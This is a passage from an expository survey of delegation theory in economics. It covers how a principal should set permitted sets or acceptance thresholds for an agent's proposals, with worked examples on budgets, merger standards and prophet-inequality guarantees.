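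The principal and agent may also disagree about facts. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), Ilinov, Matveenko, Senkov and Starkov let the principal choose among agents with different beliefs about which action is likely to be best. An agent who is more uncertain than the principal may gather more information, but the difference in beliefs also distorts the agent's choices. The agent who best balances these effects considers at least as many actions as one who shares the principal's beliefs, and sometimes more.

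### When the principal does not know the bias

Suppose the manager's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and only the manager knows which. A chief executive who knew the bias would cap the budget at 0.9 if it were 0.1 and at 0.6 if it were 0.4. Letting the manager choose between these caps fails, because the manager picks 0.9 in either case. If the bias is 0.4, the firm's average loss is then 0.102, more than if the chief executive had set a fixed budget without consulting the manager.

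With a single cap for both, the derivative used earlier becomes the average of b² minus (1 − c)². The best cap is therefore

c = 1 − √(average of b²),

or about 0.71 in this case. The expected loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the chief executive could observe the bias. A version of the ally principle still holds, since increasing either possible bias lowers the cap.

Tanner asks whether the chief executive could do better by screening managers, offering a menu of permitted sets so that each manager's choice reveals their bias. Each manager would choose a set before learning s, then choose a budget from that set. The chief executive wants more biased managers to have lower caps, but those managers most want higher ones. Tanner proves that a single cap for everyone is at least as good as any menu whose sets are all intervals.

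A menu that includes a set with a gap can separate the managers, but whether it is worth using depends on how much the principal minds large errors. Suppose the losses are proportional to the error instead of its square, so that missing by $200,000 is only twice as bad as missing by $100,000. The best single cap is then 0.75. Following the pattern of one of Tanner's examples, the chief executive could offer these two sets instead:

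- budgets from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.75
- budgets from 0.4 to 0.74

The manager with b = 0.4 never wants less than 0.4 and often wants something between 0.4 and 0.6, so he or she chooses the second set despite its slightly lower cap. The manager with b = 0.1 has more use for small budgets and chooses the first set, which has the more extreme options, even though this manager is less biased.

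The gap does not hurt the firm here, because proportional losses depend only on average overspending, which the gap leaves unchanged. The firm gains from the lower cap on the more biased manager, but by less than half a percent of the expected loss.

More generally, Tanner considers losses equal to the error raised to some power. If the power is 2 or more, a single cap is best for any number of possible biases, however likely each one is. If the power is below 2 and every possible bias is below 0.5, the best menu separates at least some agents by bias and includes a set with a gap. These results assume that all states are equally likely and that the bias is unrelated to the state.

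Regulators do sometimes offer menus. Tanner cites the American regional telephone companies, which could choose between price caps and several earnings-sharing plans. But in theory, a single cap is better for a principal who especially wants to avoid large errors. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for squared losses, that even a principal who cannot assign probabilities to the states or the biases can limit the worst-case loss by designing the rule for the largest possible bias.

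## Choosing which proposals to accept

In Holmström's budget model, every budget is available and the principal is unsure which is best. Armstrong and Vickers model the different problem of a competition authority, which can assess the merger that companies propose but not the ones they could have proposed instead.

Suppose the authority wants to maximise total welfare, the sum of companies' profits and the benefit to consumers. The obvious rule is to allow every merger that raises total welfare. A small example from Vickers (2024), in *Competition Policy and the Consumer Welfare Standard*, shows how this can go wrong. The companies can choose one of two mergers:

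| Merger | Gain in profit | Gain to consumers | Gain in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Under a total welfare standard, both mergers are acceptable, so the companies propose B, which they prefer, and total welfare rises by 2. A consumer welfare standard blocks any merger that harms consumers, including B, so the companies propose A instead, and total welfare rises by 3. The authority therefore achieves higher total welfare by using the consumer welfare standard.

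In *The Economics of Welfare Standards in Antitrust*, Farrell and Katz (2006) take the argument from the economist Bruce Lyons and illustrate it with directions on a map. If profit increases towards the east and consumer benefit towards the north, total welfare increases towards the north-east. Companies always push east, so "there is something to be said for someone adding a northerly force".

However, a consumer standard blocks some good mergers. If B is the only merger available, blocking it loses a gain of 2. Suppose B is always available and A is available with probability q. The consumer standard then yields 3q on average and the total standard yields 2, so the consumer standard is better only if q is above two thirds. The loss could be large where mergers save only fixed costs, such as the cost of a second head office. These savings do not lead companies to cut prices, so a merger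 between competitors can only hurt consumers. A consumer standard would block every such merger, however much it saved.

The consumer standard can also lead to a worse choice when both kinds of merger are available. If one merger brings 1 in profit and 1 to consumers, and another brings 5 in profit and costs consumers 1, the consumer standard blocks the second, so the total gain is 2 instead of 4. Farrell and Katz include a case of this kind and conclude that examples can't settle which standard is better in practice. They think the answer depends partly on whether the most profitable merger earns its profit by making the companies more efficient or by giving them more power to raise prices.

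Either standard affects what companies propose only if companies can predict how the authority will apply it. Vickers observes in *Should Competition Monopolise Merger Policy?* (2024) that well-advised companies have a fair idea which mergers an authority is likely to block, though there are extensive grey areas.

### The shape of the best rule

Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best possible rule instead of comparing two standards. In their model, the agent has a random number of projects, possibly none. Each project has a value y to the agent and a value v that concerns only the principal. The principal's total payoff from it is

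x = v + αy,

where α (alpha) is the weight the principal places on the agent's interests. For an authority that cares about total welfare, y is profit, v is the gain to consumers, and α is 1. If the authority cares only about consumers, α is 0. An employer who hires a manager for a fixed salary, before the manager knows which projects will be available, should also act as if α were 1. The manager will accept a lower salary for a job with more private benefits, so the employer ends up gaining from those benefits too.

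The projects are independent draws from one distribution, and the principal knows the probability of each possible number of projects. The principal and the agent move in the same order as the chief executive and the manager, and the principal can verify both v and y for the proposed project.

The best rule is to accept a project if v is at least r(y), where the threshold r can vary with y. To see why, consider all the possible projects that are worth 0.6 to the agent. The agent is indifferent between them, so the chance that it proposes one of them depends only on the share of them that the principal permits. Whatever that share is, the principal should permit the projects with the highest v. The same reasoning applies at every other value of y.

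The height of the threshold depends on what would happen after a refusal. If the principal accepts a project exactly on the threshold, the payoff is r(y) + αy. If the principal's rule excludes it, the agent turns to its next-favourite permitted project, which has a lower y, or proposes nothing. At the best threshold, the principal is indifferent between the two:

r(y) + αy = the average payoff from what the agent would propose instead,

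counting zero if the agent would propose nothing. If the left side were larger, the principal would gain by permitting slightly worse projects at that y. If it were smaller, the principal would gain by refusing slightly better ones.

The principal should therefore refuse some proposals that are better than the status quo. For example, a chief executive should not approve every project that is expected to return more than its cost of capital. Suppose the chief executive starts by accepting every project with a positive x, then raises the requirement very slightly. The projects this excludes are worth almost nothing to the firm. The manager will sometimes have another permitted project to propose instead, and it will probably be worth much more. This does not apply if the manager never has more than one project, since a refusal then cannot lead to anything better.

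The principal should also be stricter the more the agent gains from a project. If the principal rejects a project with a high y, the agent may fall back on any permitted project with a lower y, and one of these may well be good for the principal. When y is low, there are few projects to fall back on, and at y = 0 there are none, so the threshold there is zero. The lowest x that the principal accepts therefore rises with y. When α is 0, r(y) itself rises. When α is positive, r(y) may fall, because the agent's gain counts towards x, but it always falls more slowly than αy rises.

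The chief executive must be able to commit to refusing some worthwhile projects, because after refusing one and learning that the manager has no other, the chief executive would do better to accept it.

### A worked example

Armstrong and Vickers get simple formulas when the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting events that happen independently at a steady rate. This distribution is convenient because finding one project gives no information about how many others there are. Let m be the average number of projects, let α be 0, and suppose v and y are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Every project then benefits the firm, so any project refused would have been better than the status quo.

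To find the threshold, compare a refusal at y with a refusal at y + d, where d is tiny. The only difference is that, in the second case, the manager could also fall back on a project worth between y and y + d to the manager. The chance that the manager has such a project is about md. If its v is above r, the firm gets v instead of the previous fallback, which by the indifference condition was worth r on average. If its v is below r, the chief executive does not permit it and nothing changes. The average gain from such a project is

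∫ᵣ¹ (v − r) dv = (1 − r)²/2.

The threshold therefore rises at the rate r′(y) = m(1 − r)²/2, starting from r(0) = 0. The solution is

r(y) = my/(2 + my).

With an average of four projects, this becomes 4y/(2 + 4y):

| Manager's payoff y | Threshold r(y) | Chance of a permitted project with a lower y | Average v of that fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
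| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

In each row, the threshold is the product of the last two columns. Suppose a project is worth 0.5 to the manager and 0.45 to the firm. If the chief executive excludes it, there is a 75% chance that the manager has a fallback, worth 0.67 to the firm on average, and otherwise the manager has nothing to propose. Excluding the project is therefore worth 0.5 to the firm, slightly more than accepting it. The chief executive would accept a project worth the same 0.45 to the firm if it were worth only 0.25 to the manager.

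This rule excludes about 45% of possible projects. The manager has nothing to propose 11% of the time, compared with 2% if the manager could choose freely. But the firm's average payoff is 0.67, compared with 0.49 under free choice and 0.75 if the chief executive could see every project. The best flat threshold, which ignores the manager's payoff, is about 0.51 and gives the firm 0.65.

The assumption that y is spread evenly is less restrictive than it looks, because only the agent's ranking of the projects affects the principal when α is 0 and the two payoffs are independent. We can therefore read y as a percentile, so a y of 0.75 means the agent likes the project better than three quarters of all possible projects.

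In Armstrong and Vickers' own version of the example, v ranges from −1 to 1, so half of all projects harm the principal. The threshold is then my/(4 + my). Because the principal never accepts the harmful half, an average of eight projects in this version gives the same rule as an average of four in the version above.

### More projects

The more projects the manager has, the more likely it is that a refusal will lead to a good alternative, so the chief executive can afford to be stricter. The formula gives these results:

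| Average number of projects | Threshold at y = 0.5 | Threshold at y = 1 | Share of projects permitted | Firm's payoff under the best rule | Firm's payoff under free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 81% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 36% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 8% | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The firm again does no better under free choice than with a project picked at random. Its payoff approaches the maximum of 1 under the best rule, but by then the manager has very little discretion, because the chief executive permits only projects that are nearly perfect for the firm.

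Armstrong and Vickers prove that when the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution, a higher average number raises the threshold at every positive y. For other distributions that meet certain conditions, they show that giving the agent an additional, independent source of projects lowers the share of projects that the principal should permit.

Without those conditions, the result can reverse. Suppose the manager usually has no projects but occasionally has two. The rule matters only when there are two, so the chief executive should refuse some good projects. If the manager had one extra project in every case, it would usually have one and occasionally three. Refusing a good project would then usually mean getting nothing, so the chief executive should accept almost every good project, even though the manager has more projects than before. The best rule depends on how likely the agent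 is to have an alternative when it makes a proposal.

### Closer interests

Armstrong and Vickers prove that a principal who gives more weight to the agent's payoff should permit a larger share of projects. The result holds under a mild condition on the number of projects, which is met when the number is fixed or follows a Poisson distribution. It resembles the ally principle, though here the principal cares more about the agent.

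It also answers the question about mergers more exactly. If an authority wants to maximise total welfare (α = 1) and v is again uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, the threshold on consumer benefit changes at the rate m(1 − r)²/4 − 1. When companies have four possible mergers on average, this rate is zero at the starting point r = 0, so the threshold stays at zero for every level of profit, and the best rule is exactly the consumer welfare standard.

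When few mergers are available, the authority should let profitable mergers do some harm to consumers. If companies have only one possible merger on average, the best rule allows the most profitable kind (y = 1) to harm consumers by up to 0.56. If they have ten on average, the same merger must benefit consumers by at least 0.36, which is stricter than the consumer standard. These figures depend on the assumed distributions, and the exact match at an average of four is a coincidence, but they show why neither standard can be right in every industry.

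The two parties' interests can also be close because projects that are good for one tend to be good for the other. Armstrong and Vickers give examples with an average of two projects and different correlations between v and y. When the payoffs are independent, the principal permits only a third of the agent's favorite projects. When they are positively correlated, the principal permits more of them, because an agent who chooses a project with a high y will tend to choose one with a high v as well.

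### Mergers of different sizes

The model treats projects as interchangeable before the agent discovers their payoffs, but real mergers differ in visible ways, such as the size of the companies. *Merger Policy with Merger Choice* (Nocke and Whinston, 2011) studies a company that can buy one of several competitors. Each merger may be infeasible, and would change production costs by an uncertain amount. The authority wants to maximise the benefit to consumers and observes everything about the merger the companies propose, but nothing about the others.

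They found that the authority should demand more from larger mergers. A merger with the smallest competitor only has to leave consumers no worse off. Every other merger has to make them better off, and the required gain rises with the size of the company being bought. This is because, when two mergers would benefit consumers equally, the larger one adds more to the profits of the companies involved, so companies will sometimes propose a larger merger even when a smaller one would be better for consumers. The same pattern holds when the authority cares about total welfare.

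### Asking for more than a single proposal

Armstrong and Vickers agree that a principal who can check several projects can benefit from asking to see all of them. For example, if the chief executive knows that the manager has exactly two projects and can inspect both at no cost, the chief executive can achieve the first-best by demanding to see both and picking the better one.

The method fails when the number of projects is uncertain, because a manager who presents one project may have only one. It also fails if the manager can invent alternatives. For example, a company with one real merger could easily design a second that is slightly worse for everyone and present it as the other option. A permitted set gives the company no reason to do this.

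Lotteries sometimes do better than a permitted set. Suppose the manager has two projects, and each is equally likely to be good for the firm (v = 1, y = 0.5) or poor (v = 0.1, y = 0.9). The best permitted set includes only good projects. The manager has at least one good project three quarters of the time, so the firm gets 0.75 on average.

Now suppose the chief executive accepts a poor project with probability one half, and the manager cannot make a second proposal after a refusal. Proposing a poor project is worth only 0.45 to the manager on average, so the manager still proposes a good one when possible. When both projects are poor, the firm has an even chance of getting 0.1, which raises its average payoff to 0.7625. The gain here is very small, and Armstrong and Vickers doubt that many principals could commit to deciding by lottery.

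### When the agent has to search

So far the agent has received its projects without effort. If it has to look for them, a strict rule may discourage it from looking, so the principal has a reason to permit more projects. In a second model by Armstrong and Vickers, the agent searches for projects one at a time until it finds a permitted one that it wants to implement.

In the simplest version, delay does no harm, but the agent bears a cost C for each new project it finds. The agent must therefore expect enough from the search to make it worthwhile. Permitting a project with a high y encourages the agent to search more than permitting one with a low y, so the principal should accept a lower v in return for a higher y. The rate at which the principal should trade v for y is constant, so the best threshold is a straight line whatever the distribution of projects.

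With α = 0, y spread evenly from 0 to 1 and v from −1 to 1, the thresholds are:

| Cost of finding a project, C | Lowest accepted v at y = 0 | Lowest accepted v at y = 0.5 | Lowest accepted v at y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | −0.04 | −0.52 |

The threshold now falls as the agent's payoff rises, whereas it rose when the agent already had its projects. At the highest search cost in the table, the principal even accepts some harmful projects, meaning ones that are worse for it than the status quo. If it refused all harmful projects, the agent would not search. Half of all projects are harmful and the average project is worth 0.5 to the agent, so each search would bring the agent 0.25 on average at a cost of 0.3.

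A flat threshold of −0.2 would be just low enough to keep the agent searching, and would give the principal 0.40 on average. The sloping rule gives 0.44 because it accepts harmful projects only where they do most to motivate the agent, and is stricter elsewhere. The principal must again commit, this time to accepting a harmful project when the agent finds one.

Impatience can have a similar effect. Armstrong and Vickers find that when both parties are extremely impatient, the principal should accept some harmful projects whenever a larger reward makes the agent search harder. In one of their examples with very slight impatience, however, the threshold rises with y, so the rule does not always favour projects with a high y.

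Searching also changes the advice for an authority that wants to maximise total welfare. If delay costs nothing and finding a merger costs 0.1, the best rule permits a merger only if it raises total welfare by a minimum amount, which ranges from 0.92 to 1.02 depending on the merger's profitability. This is close to a total welfare standard plus a fixed margin, and the margin is higher when finding a merger costs less.

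## What a simple acceptance threshold guarantees

The best rules in Armstrong and Vickers' model depend on how the agent's payoffs are distributed, but a principal may know very little about what the agent wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg used a proof from a gambling problem to show that a flat threshold, θ (theta), on the principal's payoff is enough to guarantee half the first-best, however the agent ranks the options.

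### The gambler and the prophet

A gambler opens a row of boxes one at a time, each of which may contain a prize. The gambler knows the odds for every box but sees a prize only after opening its box, and must then either take it and stop or give it up for good. A prophet who can see into all the boxes takes the largest prize. A prophet inequality is a guarantee that the gambler can win, on average, at least a given share of the prophet's average winnings.

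Suppose there are two boxes. The first always contains $1, and the second contains $100 with probability 1/100 and is otherwise empty. The gambler averages $1 by either taking the first prize or waiting for the second. The prophet takes the $100 when it is there and the $1 when it is not, for an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = $1.99. So no guarantee that covers all cases can give the gambler much more than half the prophet's average.

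The gambler can always get half, for any number of boxes and any odds, as long as the contents of the boxes are independent. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, attributes the original theorem to Krengel and Sucheston in the late 1970s and notes that the exact figure of one half is often credited to Garling.

*Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) explains how to find the gambler's best strategy by working backwards. Take ten boxes, each equally likely to contain anything between 0 and 1. The last box is worth 0.5 on average, so the gambler should accept the ninth prize only if it is above 0.5. With this rule, a gambler who reaches the ninth box wins 0.625 on average, so 0.625 is the threshold for the eighth box. Repeating this calculation gives a threshold of 0.85 for the first box. The gambler wins 0.86 on average, compared with the prophet's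 0.91.

This strategy needs a separate threshold for almost every box, and the thresholds change if the boxes come in a different order. Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved that the gambler can secure half of the prophet's winnings with a single threshold chosen before opening any box.

### From boxes to proposals

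A principal never sees the options in sequence, but Kleinberg and Kleinberg connect delegation to the gambler's problem by lining up the options in the agent's order of preference, with the highest y first. The agent proposes its favourite permitted option, which is the first permitted one in the line. A gambler who walked along the same line and stopped at the first permitted option would choose the same one.

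In the chief executive's original example, the manager most prefers the building (worth 2 to the firm), then the packing line (7), then the supplier deal (10). A gambler who sees the values in that order and uses a threshold of 5 passes over the 2 and takes the 7, just as the manager facing the same threshold proposes the packing line. The prophet's winnings correspond to the first-best, since the prophet takes the option with the highest x.

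In the usual version of the gambler's problem, someone fixes the order of the boxes before anyone knows what is in them, but in delegation the order depends on y, which may be related to x. If y = 1 − x, for example, the projects are ordered from worst to best for the firm. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) therefore compares the agent to an "almighty adversary", who looks into every box and then arranges them in the worst possible order for the gambler. Many strategies fail against such an adversary, but Samuel-Cahn's threshold still works.

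### Proof of the one-half guarantee

Choose θ as the median of the best x, so that there is an even chance that at least one of the n options is worth θ or more to the principal. (Assume for now that such a θ exists.) Write (x − θ)⁺ for the excess of an option over the threshold, counting it as zero if the option falls short, and let S be the total expected excess:

S = E[(x₁ − θ)⁺] + … + E[(xₙ − θ)⁺].

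1. The best option is worth at most θ plus its own excess, and its own excess is at most the sum of all the excesses. The first-best is therefore at most θ + S.
2. Half of the time, at least one option passes. The agent then proposes one of those that pass, and the principal gets at least θ. This contributes at least θ/2 to the principal's average.
3. Sometimes exactly one option passes. The agent then has nothing else to propose, so the principal also gets the whole of that option's excess. For any given option, the chance that all the others fail is at least one half, because all n fail together half of the time. Whether the others fail is also independent of this option's value. Each option therefore contributes at least half of its expected excess, and together they contribute at least S/2.
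4. The principal's average payoff is therefore at least (θ + S)/2, which is at least half of the first-best.

If two or more options pass, the proof counts only θ, the least that any of them could be worth, so the guarantee holds whichever one the agent picks. It covers a manager who shares the firm's goals, one who cares only about the distance from home, and one who always proposes the least valuable project that the chief executive will accept. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for harder problems. It assumes that the principal always receives the worst outcome the agent could choose under the rule, so the agent's preferences don't affect the calculation.

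There may be no threshold that gives the even chance in the first step if single values have a positive probability. Suppose the building and the packing line are always available and the supplier deal is available 40% of the time. The best project is then worth 7 in 60% of cases, so the median is 7. If the chief executive accepts only projects worth more than 7, the firm gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, just under half of the first-best of 8.2. If the chief executive also accepts projects worth exactly 7, the firm gets 7. Samuel-Cahn proved that at least one of these two rules, accepting values above the median or accepting values at or above it, always secures at least half of the first-best.

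The same steps work for other thresholds. If q is the chance that no option passes, the principal's payoff is at least

(1 − q)θ + qS.

Now let θ be half of the first-best. By step 1, S is then at least θ, so the weighted average of the two is at least half of the first-best. The principal can therefore simply accept anything worth at least half of what choosing in person would bring on average. A third possible threshold is the one at which θ equals S. Zhang shows that the prophet inequality holds for all three thresholds and for every threshold between the lowest and the highest of them.

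### Ten projects with a threshold

These thresholds can differ a great deal. In the earlier example, there are ten projects, each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the firm, and the first-best is 0.91.

If y is independent of x, the manager's favourite among the permitted projects is an ordinary draw from the values between θ and 1. The firm gets (1 + θ)/2 on average whenever at least one project passes, so its payoff is

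(1 − θ¹⁰)(1 + θ)/2.

If y = 1 − x, the manager proposes the lowest value that passes. When k projects pass, the lowest is worth θ + (1 − θ)/(k + 1) on average. Averaging over all possible values of k gives

θ + 1/11 − θ¹⁰ − θ¹¹/11.

| Threshold θ | How the chief executive chooses it | Firm's payoff if y is independent of x | Firm's payoff if y = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free choice for the manager | 0.50 | 0.09 |
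| 0.45 | Half of the first-best | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.64 | Equal to the total expected excess S | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.73 | Best if y is independent of x | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | Best if y = 1 − x | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.93 | Median of the best project | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The proof uses the median threshold, but that is a poor choice here because it leaves the firm with no project half of the time. The thresholds of 0.73 and 0.77 do so only 4% and 7% of the time. Roughgarden concludes that a threshold should be high enough to make getting nothing a distinct possibility. That is good advice when a few options are worth far more than the rest, but these ten projects don't differ enough to justify so much risk.

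The chief executive loses very little by not knowing which kind of manager is in charge. Using a threshold of 0.77 when 0.73 would have been best, or the reverse, lowers the firm's payoff by about 0.01. Because y = 1 − x is the worst case for any threshold, a threshold of 0.77 gives the firm at least 0.78 with any manager who prefers every project to the status quo. This is 86% of the first-best, far more than the theorem guarantees.

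A wider search also no longer hurts the firm. When an opposed manager with a hundred projects could choose freely, the firm got 0.01. The best threshold is again about 0.95, and with it the firm gets about 0.95.

### Why no rule can promise more than half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that one half is the best possible guarantee by constructing a case much like the gambler's two boxes. In a simple version, the manager has ten projects. Each has a 1/1,000 chance of being a breakthrough, worth 100 to the firm but only 1 to the manager. Otherwise it is ordinary, worth 1 to the firm and 2 to the manager.

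The chance that at least one of the ten is a breakthrough is just under 1%, so the first-best is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. If the chief executive permits ordinary projects, the manager practically always proposes one, and the firm gets 1. If the chief executive permits only breakthroughs, the firm gets 100 just under 1% of the time, which averages about 1.

The chief executive might try permitting only some of the ordinary projects. Kleinberg and Kleinberg allow for this by letting their values vary slightly, so that a rule can tell them apart. Let p be the chance that any given project is both ordinary and permitted. The firm gets about 1 whenever the manager has at least one such project, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It benefits from a breakthrough only if none of the other n − 1 projects is a permitted ordinary one, which adds about (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average.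 The total is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is largest when p = 1/n. With ten projects it comes to 1.04, only slightly better than permitting all ordinary projects or none. As the number of projects and the value of a breakthrough both grow, the best payoff approaches 1 and the first-best approaches 2.

More elaborate procedures without a lottery do no better, because each amounts to letting the manager choose from a permitted set. Suppose the chief executive asks the manager to rank all the projects and promises to approve the one ranked second. The manager can get any project approved by ranking it second, so the chief executive has in effect permitted all of them.

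Bechtel and Dughmi show that lotteries can help a great deal in some such cases. Suppose a safe project is always available and worth 1 to each party. A risky project is available one time in ten and is worth 10 to the firm and 0.9 to the manager. The first-best is 1.9, but no permitted set gives the firm more than 1 on average. Suppose instead that the chief executive always accepts the risky project and accepts the safe one with probability 0.8. The manager then expects 0.8 from proposing the safe project and 0.9 from proposing the risky one, so the manager proposes the risky one whenever it is available. The firm's average payoff rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72.

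The lottery works because the manager likes the risky project almost as much as the safe one. If the risky project were worth almost nothing to the manager, the chief executive would have to reject the safe project nearly every time to make the risky one more attractive. Bechtel and Dughmi prove that in that case the best lottery is no better than the best permitted set, so lotteries do not improve the guarantee of one half.

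### Better guarantees when x and y are independent

The manager likes breakthroughs least in the case that limits the guarantee to one half. If the manager's preferences are independent of x, Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a flat threshold secures a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They assume that the options are drawn from the same distribution and that no single value of x or y has positive probability.

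The reasoning is short if the threshold admits exactly the best 1/n of all possible options, which differs slightly from Kleinberg and Kleinberg's threshold. Let A be the average x among those options. A principal choosing directly would take any given option with probability 1/n, since each is equally likely to be the best. The options taken cannot be better on average than the top 1/n of all possible options, so the first-best is at most A.

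With the threshold in place, the agent picks among the permitted options for reasons unrelated to x, so its proposal is worth A on average. All n options fail to meet the threshold with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than 1/e. The principal therefore gets at least (1 − 1/e)A on average.

The condition about exact values matters because, without it, the best threshold may secure only about half of the first-best. Suppose every project has a small chance, 1/(nH), of being worth a very large amount H, and is otherwise worth exactly 1. Let the manager's preferences be unrelated to these values. If the threshold admits the ordinary projects, the manager in effect proposes a random project, worth 1 + 1/n on average. If it excludes them, the firm gets H with a probability of about 1/H, for an average of about 1. The first-best is again close to 2. The proof for 63% relies on admitting about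 one project in n, but here a threshold must admit either all of the ordinary projects or none of them. Samuel-Cahn had found a similar case for the gambler, with three possible prizes, and *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities* (2024) analyses it in detail.

A principal who can see y as well as x can do better still. When the prizes in all the boxes have the same odds, a gambler can secure about 74.5% of the prophet's winnings by setting a higher threshold for early boxes than for late ones. Kleinberg and Kleinberg apply this to delegation by treating options that pay the agent more (higher y) as boxes opened earlier. The threshold for x therefore rises with y, as it does in Armstrong and Vickers' best rule.

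The 74.5% figure is for large numbers of options. For n options, Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove a share of 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), which is zero for six options and exceeds the 63% from a flat threshold only when there are at least 40. The principal may do much better than this in particular cases. With the ten projects above and y independent of x, Armstrong and Vickers' condition for the best threshold gives thresholds of 0.84 for the manager's most preferred kind of project, 0.74 for one in the middle of the manager's ranking and zero for the least preferred. The firm then gets 0.85, compared with 0.83 from the best flat threshold, so learning the manager's payoffs is worth about 0.02.

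Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that neither figure can be improved under its own conditions. Their example for the 63% again uses rare breakthroughs, but the manager now neither seeks nor avoids them. Suppose breakthroughs are likely enough that the first-best is about 2.39, where an ordinary project is worth 1. The best the chief executive can do without seeing y is to admit about one project in n, which gives the firm 1.51, or about 63% of the first-best.

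### What the guarantee requires

The principal has to know the distribution of x and the number of options, because both determine the threshold. Suppose the chief executive sets the threshold at 0.93, the median for ten projects, but the manager has found only two. If y is independent of x, the firm gets 0.13 on average, less than a fifth of the first-best of 0.67. The principal does not need to know anything about y. Kleinberg and Kleinberg infer that knowing how widely the agent has searched matters more than knowing how much the agent likes the proposal.

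The values of x must also be independent across options. Suppose there are three projects:

| Project | Value to the firm | Chance that it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 100% |
| Medium | 100 | 1% |
| Large | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose also that the medium project is available whenever the large one is, and that the manager always prefers the smaller project. The first-best is then 2.98. The manager proposes the smallest project in whatever set the chief executive permits. Each project is worth 1 to the firm on average, so the firm gets about a third of the first-best. With n projects that follow the same pattern, the share falls to about 1/n.

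The guaranteed share cannot fall below 1/n if the principal can tell the n options apart in advance, because permitting only the option with the highest average x always secures at least that much. Hill and Kertz found the same limit for a gambler whose prizes depend on one another, and *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming* (2026) extends their result to more general choices.

The agent's payoffs need no such restriction. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* that the guarantee of one half still holds if the agent's payoffs depend in any way on the principal's and on one another. For example, the manager might like a project only because it would spoil the chances of a better one.

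A threshold is useless if the manager can claim that every project meets it, so the principal must be able to verify x. Bechtel and Dughmi think this assumption is reasonable in many cases, such as when a recruitment agency submits a candidate's CV or companies submit a detailed analysis of their merger. The principal must also be able to commit to the threshold.

The theorem guarantees half of the possible improvement over the status quo, which is less reassuring if the status quo is bad. Suppose a firm will lose $100 million unless it adopts a rescue plan, and the best available plan would reduce the loss by $90 million on average. With half of that improvement, $45 million, the firm could still expect to lose $55 million, compared with $10 million under the first-best. Harmful proposals are less of a problem, because any threshold above zero excludes them and a principal choosing in person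 would reject them too.

The last requirement is that the agent gains from having a proposal accepted. Abdi and colleagues give the simplest case in which this requirement fails, with a single option worth 1 to the principal and 0 to the agent. The agent loses nothing by staying silent, and if it stays silent, the principal gets nothing under any rule. Any positive payoff would make the agent propose the option.

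An opposed agent satisfies this requirement only if it still prefers the permitted options to the status quo. A manager with y = 1 − x ranks the firm's best projects lowest but still prefers them to doing nothing. If y = 0.9 − x instead, the manager prefers doing nothing to any project worth more than 0.9 to the firm, and so never proposes anything under the median threshold of 0.93. Under a threshold of 0.77, this manager makes no proposal about a quarter of the time, compared with 7% when y = 1 − x. If y = −x, every gain to the firm is an equal loss to the manager, who therefore never proposes a project that benefits the firm, whatever the threshold.

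## Why the rule must be fixed in advance

A threshold works only if the manager believes that the chief executive will refuse proposals below it. In the ten-project example, with the manager's preferences unrelated to the firm's and a threshold of 0.73, the manager could ignore the threshold and propose a favourite project worth 0.4 to the firm. The chief executive would rather accept it, because refusing brings zero. A manager who foresees this proposes the favourite of all ten, whatever the chief executive has announced, and the firm's average payoff falls from 0.83 to 0.5. With an opposed manager (y = 1 − x), the average payoff falls from 0.78 under the best threshold to 0.09.

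Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. A principal can also be tempted to refuse a project that it promised to accept. If it promised to accept some harmful projects to keep an agent searching, it would rather refuse once the agent has found one. Similarly, a principal may want to skip a costly test that it promised to run.

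### Asking for another proposal

The chief executive might hope to avoid the problem by refusing a poor proposal and waiting for a better one. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023) studies a principal who tries this. In each round, the principal announces which projects are acceptable for now, and the agent either takes one or stays silent. The principal cannot make binding promises about later rounds.

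Li proves that if the agent is patient enough, the only possible outcome is that the principal permits everything in the first round and the agent takes its favourite. In the original example, the building, the packing line and the supplier deal were worth 9, 5 and 1 to the manager. The manager is patient enough if waiting a round reduces a project's value to the manager by less than four ninths.

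Suppose the chief executive bans the building now but will certainly permit it next round. A manager who has the building available will wait, so the ban only delays the project, and the chief executive would do better to lift it at once. The chief executive won't keep the ban indefinitely either. The longer the manager stays silent, the more likely it seems that the building is the only project available. Li assumes this is always possible. Since the building is worth 2 to the firm, the chief executive eventually permits it.

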